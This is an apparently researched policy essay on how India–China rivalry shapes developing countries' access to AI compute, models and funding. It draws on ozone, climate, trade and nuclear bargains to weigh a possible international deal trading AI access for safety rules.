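India's subsidised compute could be useful to its neighbours, but India built the scheme for its own people. Opening it to others would be cheap. At 65 rupees per chip per hour, running 100 chips all year would cost about 57 million rupees, or roughly $600,000. That much compute would be enough for a university in Nepal or Kenya to adapt open models to local languages. India might also be able to spare the chips, since Rhodium Group found that Indian users leave much of the country's data-centre capacity idle.

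The AI Impact Declaration comes closest to shared compute in its passage on science. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that participants recognised the value of shared research infrastructure and took note of a voluntary network of scientific institutions that would pool their research capabilities. Such a network could one day let a laboratory in Dhaka use a computer in Bangalore, but the participants did not promise any member computing time.

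India also receives compute. Joshi reports that India and the UAE formalised their supercomputer deal in May 2026, when Modi visited Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the machine with the American chipmaker Cerebras. So far, India has gained more computing power from this partnership than any developing country is known to have gained from India.

India has delivered more through digital public infrastructure. Ethiopia runs its national identity system on MOSIP, open-source software from an institute in Bangalore, and can change the code without India's permission. The World Bank helped fund the Ethiopian system, approving $350 million in December 2023, whereas India is paying directly in Sri Lanka.

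Identity software can make AI more useful, though it isn't AI itself. For example, a model that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of medicines needs each patient's full record, which a clinic can't assemble if three hospitals have registered the same person under different names. The UN's 2025 report similarly says that digital public infrastructure in general should help countries build large national data sets.

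### Could Beijing withhold its strongest models?

By early July 2026, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. The talks covered both open and closed models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

The rules the government proposed on 16 October are milder than those talks suggested. They cover 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to companies that deploy a model overseas if it contains restricted technology. They would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program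 send requests to another. Technology that is already public would also be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

China's first decisions under the new system were permissive. Exporters had to begin registering some transfers on the day the ministry published the draft. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. It also describes the licences for open-source releases as automatic. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

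The effect on a smaller state depends on how it uses the models:

- A ministry that has already downloaded a model can keep using it, since Beijing cannot recall the file. But the model will age. A tool that checks government software for security holes in 2026 may miss attacks that hackers design with the models of 2028.
- A ministry that uses a Chinese model through an API would be outside the proposed controls. It would still depend on a company that can raise prices or close the account, and its data would leave its own servers.
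- A ministry that wants a Chinese company to install a restricted model in a local data centre might have to wait for a licence.

The last ministry is trying hardest to be independent, but it has the most to lose from the draft. Indian officials accepted DeepSeek's models on the condition that they run on Indian servers, and other governments have the same reasons to keep health or tax records at home. Under the proposed rules, a government could find it easier to send its data to a Chinese company than to run a restricted Chinese model on domestic servers.

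Beijing has commercial reasons not to restrict access to Chinese models. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thinks cutting off all access to new models could ruin China's ability to compete abroad. Chatham House expects limits on downloads to make the models less popular, which would also weaken China's case for leading on AI rules. But Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models is not guaranteed to continue.

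China also has reasonable safety concerns about releasing open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Trivium China gives the example of an open Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried many governments. Attackers could use it against China, or against a third country that would then blame China. A Chinese limit on the most dangerous models could therefore make smaller states safer while reducing their access to AI. A bank in Barbados would be safer if nobody released such a model, even though a university there might have liked to use it.

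American decisions can also interrupt the supply. New US rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad have delayed models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder to distil their models, meaning to train a new model on a stronger one's answers. An African government that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington may therefore still depend on it indirectly.

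### The UN fund

A shared fund would let small states get help without having to please India or China. A UN advisory body recommended one in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide." Before the Geneva Dialogue, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. In a speech published by the UN, he said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

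The fund's $3 billion is modest for the task. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million. Kenya's Chinese-financed data centre and smart-city project cost more than seven times as much. The money would go further if it paid for regional computing centres or went only to the poorest countries.

There is no public record of any government, including India and China, pledging money to the fund, which was still a proposal in the second half of 2026. In July, South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) asked governments to establish it, and in September the Congolese prime minister backed it in New York. The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue called sustained investment essential, but the four areas of agreement in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* do not include a fund.

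The UN's 2025 report contains several ways to raise the money, all of them voluntary. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, they include:

- AI development bonds. Investors would lend money now, and donors would repay them later from their pledges. This speeds up the spending but doesn't replace the donors.
- Conditional debt forgiveness. A lender would cancel a debt if the borrower spent the money on AI capacity. China could do this with its own loans, for example by cancelling part of what Kenya owes for its data centre in return for Kenyan spending on training.
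- Grants that depend on results. These protect donors from waste, but a country may need the money before it can produce any results. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries did not even have a national AI strategy, according to the UN's report.

If India and China were competing hard for the loyalty of developing countries, a $100 million pledge to the fund would be an easy way to do it, but neither has made one. That sum would cover only 3% of the target, yet it would make the donor the largest contributor and embarrass its rival. Both may be waiting for the fund to exist, or they may think that rich countries should pay. They might also prefer to spend through their own programmes, because a ministry that receives a UN grant has little reason to thank New Delhi or Beijing.

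### Kenya, Indonesia and Malaysia

Kenya endorsed India's declaration and signed with WAICO, but its dealings with both sponsors began well before that. In 2019, it agreed to borrow from China for the data centre at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. In December 2023, when President William Ruto visited New Delhi, India agreed to share its experience of digital public systems and offered a $250 million credit line for farm machinery. The Indian credit came more than four years after the Chinese loan and was for a different purpose, so it is hard to see how Kenya could have used either offer to improve the other. The largest promise of AI infrastructure came from Microsoft and the UAE's G42, which in May 2024 announced a $1 billion investment package for Kenya, centred on a geothermal-powered data centre.

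Indonesia is also on both lists. Alibaba has run cloud data centres there since 2018, and Tencent promised in November 2024 to invest $500 million by 2030. These are commercial investments, so Indonesian customers pay for the service. They benefit from a wider choice of suppliers, since Microsoft had announced $1.7 billion for cloud and AI in Indonesia a few months before Tencent's promise. Indonesian companies can use competition between the two to negotiate a lower price for computing time. India and Indonesia signed a memorandum on digital development in January 2025, but it came without comparable investment, so it gives those companies little help in negotiating.

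India's training offer to a single country can match or exceed China's. In 2024 India offered 100 places to Malaysia, which signed with WAICO but is not on India's list of endorsers. China's 5,000 places over five years average about 38 for each developing country, though China is unlikely to divide them equally and also trains people through other programmes.

Chinese companies have brought Malaysia much more money. In June 2024, ByteDance planned to spend about $2.1 billion on an AI centre there, and many Chinese developers rent computing power in the southern state of Johor. The American rules that The News International describes could hurt this business, because Malaysian data centres could lose their Chinese customers if the United States stops Chinese companies from using American chips abroad.

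In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips for a national system. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so, and the trade ministry said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it. The United States had just warned companies around the world about using those chips. Malaysia's dealings with India played no visible part in the episode.

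### Did either rival improve its offer?

Nothing in these three cases suggests that a government got more from China because India was present, or more from India because China was. The wider timeline doesn't suggest it either. India presented its shared platforms in February 2026 and China made its training pledge in July, but China had proposed WAICO a year before the pledge. It also offered the training to developing countries in general, whether or not they had said yes to India.

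India did not visibly increase its offer afterwards. In September, Jaishankar promised to include AI in India's partnerships with the Global South, but the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote does not mention money or computing power. Less than two weeks earlier, Xi had proposed the BRICS open-source community that CKGSB Knowledge describes while in New Delhi, so Jaishankar's promise would have been a good opportunity for India to respond with a larger offer.

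Negotiations are private, so a Kenyan minister may well have mentioned a Chinese price to an Indian official without the public knowing. To prove that this won better terms, a researcher would need India's offers from before and after the Chinese bid, but governments rarely publish even the final contract. However, China's best-known AI offers, such as free models and training, are open to all developing countries on standard terms, which leaves little room for one state to get a special deal.

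Smaller states are more likely to have gained from American competition. In July, the US government invited applications for three projects under Pax Silica, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, according to Tanner and colleagues. The money will pay for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot in Panama's ports. Panama had joined Pax Silica only the month before. The prospect of funding may have been part of the reason, though Panama's canal would make it a natural choice for a shipping project anyway.

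### Cobalt, platinum and bargaining power

China and the United States both want cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not India is interested. The country mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, most of which goes into batteries. It stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The limit for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. The price of cobalt more than doubled during 2025.

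The Congo has also used its minerals to get better terms from China. Under Western pressure, it had reduced a minerals-for-infrastructure deal to $3 billion. Congolese state auditors complained in 2023 that the Chinese partners had built too little, and the deal was renegotiated. In March 2024, the partners agreed to raise infrastructure spending to $7 billion, with payments depending on the price of copper. This is a much clearer improvement in Chinese terms than anything in AI diplomacy. India made no competing bid, and the auditors' findings and the value of the mines are enough to explain the improvement, though growing American interest may have helped.

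India could become a more serious buyer. In 2025, Zambia gave India the right to explore 9,000 square kilometres for copper and cobalt, just across the border from the Congolese mines. But China refines most of the world's cobalt and India refines very little, so India cannot yet replace China as a customer.

South Africa mines about 70% of the world's platinum and most of its ruthenium. Manufacturers use both metals in data centre hard disks, which links South Africa to AI more directly than cobalt links the Congo. But when the United States imposed a 30% tariff on South African goods in August 2025, it protected its own supply by exempting platinum and several other minerals, while taxing goods such as fruit and wine. A mineral gives a government leverage only if the government is willing to withhold it. South Africa needs the jobs and export income from its mines, and it did not withhold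 its minerals.

South Africa's foreign minister wants to process more minerals at home, and Indonesia has shown that this is possible. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese companies that needed the metal built smelters there. Exports of processed nickel grew many times over, although Chinese companies own most of the smelting capacity. South Africa would find this harder because of its high electricity prices, which have already closed many of its ferrochrome smelters and would be just as much of a problem for data centres.

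Mineral exporters can also undermine one another. Indonesia is the second-largest producer of cobalt, which it mines alongside its nickel, so when the Congo restricts exports, Indonesian producers can sell more at a higher price. Battery makers can also switch to cobalt-free designs, and more of them will do so the longer the Congo keeps the price up.

In Geneva, the South Centre proposed that developing countries treat the data used to train AI similarly, by classifying it as a sovereign resource, controlling how companies collect it and sharing in the profits. Data is harder to withhold than cobalt because a company only needs to copy it once. A country could still bargain over records that are not yet public, such as medical scans or recordings of a language that few models handle well.

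Even a government with strong leverage may not use it to bargain for AI resources. Only about a fifth of Congolese people have electricity, and a large data centre would compete with homes and the mines for power. In December 2025, the Congo signed a US-brokered peace agreement with Rwanda and, on the same day, a partnership that gives American companies better access to its minerals. Rebels backed by Rwanda held the largest cities in the east of the country at the time, so the government had good reason to seek help with the war before chips.

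## What do earlier bargains on ozone, climate, trade and nuclear weapons suggest?

India and China negotiated on the same side over the ozone layer in 1990 and climate change in 2009, despite their unresolved border dispute. At the World Trade Organization (WTO) they are on opposite sides of an investment agreement, and the main nuclear treaty gives them different legal status. Smaller states did best on ozone, where India and China demanded money that others could share.

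### The ozone fund

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of help with substitutes. India and China refused to join. They used few CFCs at the time, but they had more than a third of the world's people, and according to one forecast, they would account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008.

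The Protocol's members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. This gave countries that imported all their CFCs a strong reason to join, but the reason was weaker for India and China, which could make their own and might have supplied other countries that stayed out. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989.

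The two governments made similar demands for different reasons. China proposed a fund in 1989 and wanted rich countries to pay for all of it. It hoped to keep its exports growing while its factories switched to substitutes, and its environment agency stood to gain authority by managing the money. India was more worried about depending on foreign companies for the substitutes, so it pressed for technology. About two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government hardly knew how to find. Many Indian officials also thought rich countries had caused the problem and should solve it.

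Rich countries gave way and agreed to a fund at a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) meeting in London in June 1990. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets the fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined the protocol. The text does not name India or China, but they were widely understood to be the missing countries. Britain promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

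Later records show how the extra $80 million was added. China joined in June 1991. According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), the agency's director said that the fund would therefore have to rise to $200 million. A British minister told Parliament that the members had agreed, according to Hansard (1991). India joined in 1992, and by that December the British government put the fund at $240 million, according to Hansard (1992). So $40 million was tied to China's membership, and the other $40 million was probably tied to India's, though the minister did not give a reason for the later increase.

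India and China also helped win rules that protected poorer members. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, rich and developing countries had equal weight on the committee that ran the fund. If members had to vote, a decision needed a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group, so neither side could outvote the other. The amended Protocol also tied developing countries' ability to comply to the money and technology they received. A country that did not get enough help could notify the other members, who could not start proceedings against it until they had considered its case.

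Donors paid the Multilateral Fund late. By October 1992, it had received about three-quarters of the pledges for 1991 and half of those for 1992, according to UNEP's *Report by the Chairman of the Executive Committee* (1992). The fund still grew, and it lists a budget of $510 million for the next three years.

China received the most money, almost $150 million of the roughly $570 million the fund had allocated by May 1997, according to GAO's *International Environment*, a report by the US Congress's auditors. But more than 100 countries received something, and smaller ones did not have to wait for China. The first nine national plans the fund approved included those of Costa Rica, Ghana and Zambia. Ghana and Zambia had joined the Protocol before the fund existed, so they had little left to bargain with and benefited because India and China held out.

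### Copenhagen and the small islands

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, India and China negotiated as a group with Brazil and South Africa. The coalition was called BASIC, after the countries' initials. *The G-77, BASIC, and global climate governance* describes this as the first time the four had come together in this form.

The four wanted to keep the division in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which only rich countries had binding emission limits. Many small island states wanted limits on large developing countries too, because emissions raise the sea by the same amount wherever they come from. Tuvalu, whose highest land is less than five metres above the sea, proposed a new protocol and asked for an open committee to discuss it. China and India objected. Legal Planet's *A Rift Appears Within the G77 + China* (2009) explains that the island states preferred an open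 committee because the alternative was private talks.

Other islands and some African countries backed Tuvalu, according to Project 2049 Institute's *Heated exchange* (2009). India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, conceded in The Hindu that the G77 was "not a monolith" on climate change. India and China had never been closer on the subject, and the islands were objecting partly to their agreement.

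On the last night of the Copenhagen climate conference, the leaders of the United States and the BASIC countries (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) settled the main points of the Copenhagen Accord among themselves. The Accord set no binding limits on emissions. Several developing countries, including Tuvalu, refused to accept it, so the full conference only "took note" of it. The island states were also divided, since the Maldives supported the Accord.

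Whande's *The role of BASIC Countries in the Climate Change Negotiations after Copenhagen* reports both praise for the four BASIC countries for saving the talks and anger at them for joining a process that excluded others. The four gained the most because they kept their freedom to let emissions grow. Smaller states got a promise that rich countries would raise $100 billion a year by 2020, but the donors did not reach that amount until 2022. But at its next meeting, in January 2010, BASIC called for rich countries to pay $10 billion that year, with priority for the poorest countries, small islands and Africa.

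A writer for the American think tank CFR argues that the unity of developing countries had mainly protected the large ones, which could resist concessions "under the cloak of protecting the world's poorest". The group began to split in the last few days of the climate talks, largely because of an offer of finance. In the writer's view, the split did some good because it put pressure on countries whose emissions mattered.

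### India alone at the WTO

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement is meant to make investing in member countries easier, for example by simplifying permits and publishing rules. China first raised the subject at the WTO's General Council in 2016 and later built a large majority for an agreement. By March 2026, 128 members had joined, but they needed the consent of every WTO member to make it part of the organisation's rules.

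India refused that consent at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 28 March 2026. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Cameroon and Mozambique, which spoke for the African Group, pleaded with India because they hoped the agreement would bring more investment to Africa. Bruegel's *EU policy on the World Trade Organization* (2026) confirms that the conference ended without consensus.

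Kanth says around 130 members supported the decision India opposed, while Chicken Farmers of Canada's *Geneva Watch* (2026) reports that 165 of the 166 did. The counts probably differ because about 130 had joined the agreement and the rest were willing to let them add it to the rules. South Africa had long opposed such agreements among only some of the members, but IDOS's *After Yaoundé* (2026) found it willing to compromise before the conference, which left India without its most important ally.

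Indian officials defend the veto on principle. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that adding the agreement would undermine the WTO's foundations, and that members should first agree on safeguards for all deals of this kind. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India might instead want leverage in other disputes. IDOS offers some support for this, reporting that India seemed to be exploring ways to let the agreement pass shortly before blocking it.

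Rivalry with China may have hardened India's position, but it can't be the only reason. India has also objected to adding an agreement on electronic commerce led by Australia, Japan and Singapore, all friendly to India.

In this dispute, few countries followed India in opposing the Chinese-led agreement. Afghanistan, the Maldives and Pakistan were among its 128 members, and Bangladesh joined around the time of the conference. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had also joined. They are the three BRICS countries that, like India, are missing from the named signatories of WAICO. Because they joined this agreement over India's objections, it is less likely that they avoided WAICO for India's sake.

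Nobody gained much from the outcome. India kept a bargaining chip, but Srivastava (2026), a former Indian trade official who approves of the veto, warns in *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* that India should avoid looking isolated. African governments can still simplify their own permits, but they can't use the WTO to assure investors that the new rules will last.

The Global South was close to unanimous on this issue, yet India, one of its two largest members, still stopped the rest. The same could happen to AI rules in any organisation that needs every member's consent, but not in the UN General Assembly, where India has one vote and no veto.

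### The nuclear cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an older deal that exchanged access to technology for restraint. Most members promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, but India did not test one until 1974, so it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons. Both governments attacked the treaty as unfair. China nevertheless joined in 1992 and kept its weapons legally, while India has never joined.

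The date later became part of the rivalry. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters, made an exception that let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India. India applied to join in 2016, but China has resisted, mainly on the ground that India has not signed the treaty.

Smaller states gained from having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. But smaller states have not got the disarmament they were promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they gave up one way of pressing for it. When the treaty came up for extension in 1995, South Africa helped negotiate a compromise and the members extended it indefinitely, so smaller states could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

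At the UN in 2017, 122 countries, most of them developing, voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. India and China stayed away from the negotiations. The countries in favour were able to agree on a text without them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

| Case | India and China | Smaller developing states | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Both held out for money and technology | Many had already joined and shared in the fund | China received the most money, but over 100 countries got some |
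| Copenhagen | Negotiated together against binding limits | Split, with several islands against the two | BASIC kept its freedom to emit, and smaller states got a promise of finance |
| Investment agreement | On opposite sides | Mostly with China | India kept a bargaining chip |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | China recognised as a nuclear power, India outside | Nearly all joined | The five recognised powers, and states that avoided a nuclear-armed neighbour |
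| Nuclear ban treaty | Both stayed away | Mostly united | Supporters got a legal ban that does not bind the nuclear powers |

In these cases, the South's unity did not depend simply on whether India and China agreed. Their agreement helped other developing countries on ozone because a fund can pay many countries. On climate, it did not help Tuvalu, because India and China wanted permission to increase the emissions that threatened it.

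### Trading access for restraint

An AI bargain could work like the one on ozone. Ghana, for example, could agree to let inspectors into any data centre above a certain size, report serious incidents and enforce limits on training the most powerful models. In return, it would get computing time, tested models and training for its own evaluators.

Researchers have proposed versions of this for several years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would offer members safe AI technology if they accepted rules such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also treats shared resources as a way to attract states behind the frontier. It cites a 2025 study of benefit-sharing by Claire Dennis and colleagues, which suggests that leading states might want the exchange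 too because it could increase their share of the world market. A deal designed for that purpose would leave developing countries as customers, the role Malaysia's foreign minister wants them to escape.

The review also describes a proposal to penalize countries that stay out. Countries that met international standards would get a certificate, and certified countries would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The ozone agreement used a similar threat alongside its fund.

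These proposals often make vague promises of access. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, would limit the computing power for advanced AI. One article calls for governments to "collaborate in good-faith" on spreading AI's benefits around the world, but it sets no sum, fund or deadline. India and China refused a similar promise on ozone in 1987. The 1990 version succeeded because it had a budget and a committee that could spend it.

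Money need not be the main obstacle. The ozone fund's $240 million would be worth roughly $550 million today, less than a fifth of the $3 billion that the UN wants for AI. But the ozone formula would not suit AI. The fund paid the extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. A country with no frontier AI companies gives up almost nothing when it accepts a limit on frontier training, so it would receive almost nothing under the same formula. Most of the money would go to China and a few countries with large plans, such as the UAE. Ghana would receive more if the bargain paid according to need.

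Paying countries to stop something can also encourage them to start it. In 1996, China asked the ozone fund for money to convert a plant that made halons, another group of ozone-destroying chemicals, while it was building new halon plants. The fund's committee decided not to pay in such cases. Under a separate rule, it also refused money for any plant built after August 1995. A government might similarly build a training centre so that an AI fund would pay to limit it. A cut-off date would prevent this, but India resents the cut-off date in the nuclear treaty.

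CFCs were also easier to restrict than AI because factories could replace them with a substitute, whereas a very capable AI model may be both dangerous and helpful. A bargain could partly separate the danger from the benefits by limiting the training of new frontier models while sharing older, tested models and the computers to run them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international project on advanced AI that would similarly release its results only after checking that they were safe.

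### Which side would China and India be on?

China has some of the world's most capable models, so a limit on frontier training would bind its companies almost immediately. But it could still ask for payment as a developing country, as it did on ozone.

Much would depend on how negotiators decided which countries qualified for help. Under the ozone agreement, a developing country was eligible if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. A similar per-person rule for AI would favour China, because Epoch AI's estimates of AI compute, adjusted for population, put China at about 0.6 times the world average and the United States at about 17 times. A rule based on the size of a country's largest training run would group China with the United States.

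The ozone rule also shows that some developing countries can end up paying. In 1990, Singapore and the UAE used too much of the ozone-depleting chemicals to qualify for help, so the fund's scale set their annual contributions at about $69,000 and $119,000, respectively. Both would also be obvious contributors to an AI fund because they are wealthy and the UAE has large data centres.

China's cooperation would matter more than any other developing country's. As long as Chinese companies give away strong models, a government such as Kenya's has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access to American ones. China could use that position to ask for large concessions, such as an end to American limits on chip sales. It might also decide that its free models already earn it enough goodwill, and that it need not share the credit with a joint fund.

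India would probably start on the receiving side, since it lacks frontier models and wants more compute. In 1990 it could threaten to produce CFCs, but it can't threaten to produce large numbers of frontier models soon. It does have a huge market, and it is building data centres that foreign companies could rent. If India stayed outside a limit on training, a developer might move its largest training runs there.

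India would also have a reason, apart from its present needs, to refuse a treaty that allowed only countries that had trained a frontier model by 2027 to keep doing so. China would qualify and India would not, as happened with the cutoff date in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan's warning about pacing as gatekeeping would then apply to India as well. India would more easily accept a rule that let countries qualify once they could meet safety standards, though China might prefer the fixed date. The rivalry could plausibly harm a future agreement in this way, because the two countries would disagree about its rules as well as its host.

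### Would a united South strengthen frontier safety rules?

Supporters of a broad agreement expect it to be more legitimate. *MAGIC* argues that including all countries and building benefit-sharing into the project would lead people to see it as an effort for all humanity. It also points out that developing countries would suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI but can't control large technology companies on their own. Many of these governments would see a rule that Washington and Beijing wrote together as the work of a cartel.

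A wider agreement should also be harder to evade. In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's 60 members already accounted for more than 90% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. They still wanted India and China to join, because growth in non-member countries could have cancelled out their cuts. AI compute is similarly concentrated in the United States and China. But a company that disliked the rules in both could look for a third country with cheap electricity and no inspectors, and it would have fewer to choose from with each developing country that joined the agreement.

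Sceptics answer that developing countries can agree only on access, so a united South would put access first and accept weak safety rules in return. The texts BRICS has produced so far support this view. Sharing compute widely could also leave inspectors with more developers to watch.

The ozone talks are the best evidence against the sceptics. At the London meeting in 1990, governments created the fund and replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The poorer countries' demands for money did not prevent the stricter rules and may have made them possible.

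Two years later, the pattern was less encouraging. According to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992), most developing countries supported a faster phase-out by rich countries in principle. But many insisted that the new deadlines should not automatically apply to them, and most feared that controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide, would hurt their economies.

For most of the Global South, a delay of that kind would do little harm in AI. Giving Kenya ten extra years to comply with rules on training frontier models would hardly make the world less safe, because no Kenyan company trains them. The danger is that China would get the same ten years. That delay was tolerable for refrigerators, but AI models change a great deal within a year.

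The G77 issues its statements together with China, so a joint demand for lenient treatment could protect Chinese laboratories from outside inspection in the name of poorer countries that have no laboratories. India might welcome the same protection for companies it hopes to develop. Smaller states would then be supporting a position that makes them less safe, as the island states believed they were doing in the climate talks at Copenhagen.

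The effect of Southern unity therefore probably depends on the rule. A united South could strengthen mandatory testing, incident reporting and liability, since nearly all the companies that would pay for these are American or Chinese. It would be more likely to weaken limits on training, because India and China would both have reasons to seek exemptions and other Southern countries would have little reason to oppose them. Neither government has shown much enthusiasm for mandatory outside testing, so smaller states would need to insist even on rules of the first kind.

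Kenya, South Africa and Barbados would have something to trade, because China values the G77's support and India wants to be seen as its voice. They could agree to back a joint demand for compute only if the same text also asked for independent tests of frontier models. This would fail if one of them accepted a better deal for itself, and the two-state example of leverage has the same weakness. Tuvalu pressed its demand in the middle of the climate conference, when the large countries' positions were already fixed. Small states that want safety rules in an AI bargain would do better to set their condition before the G77 agrees on what to ask for.
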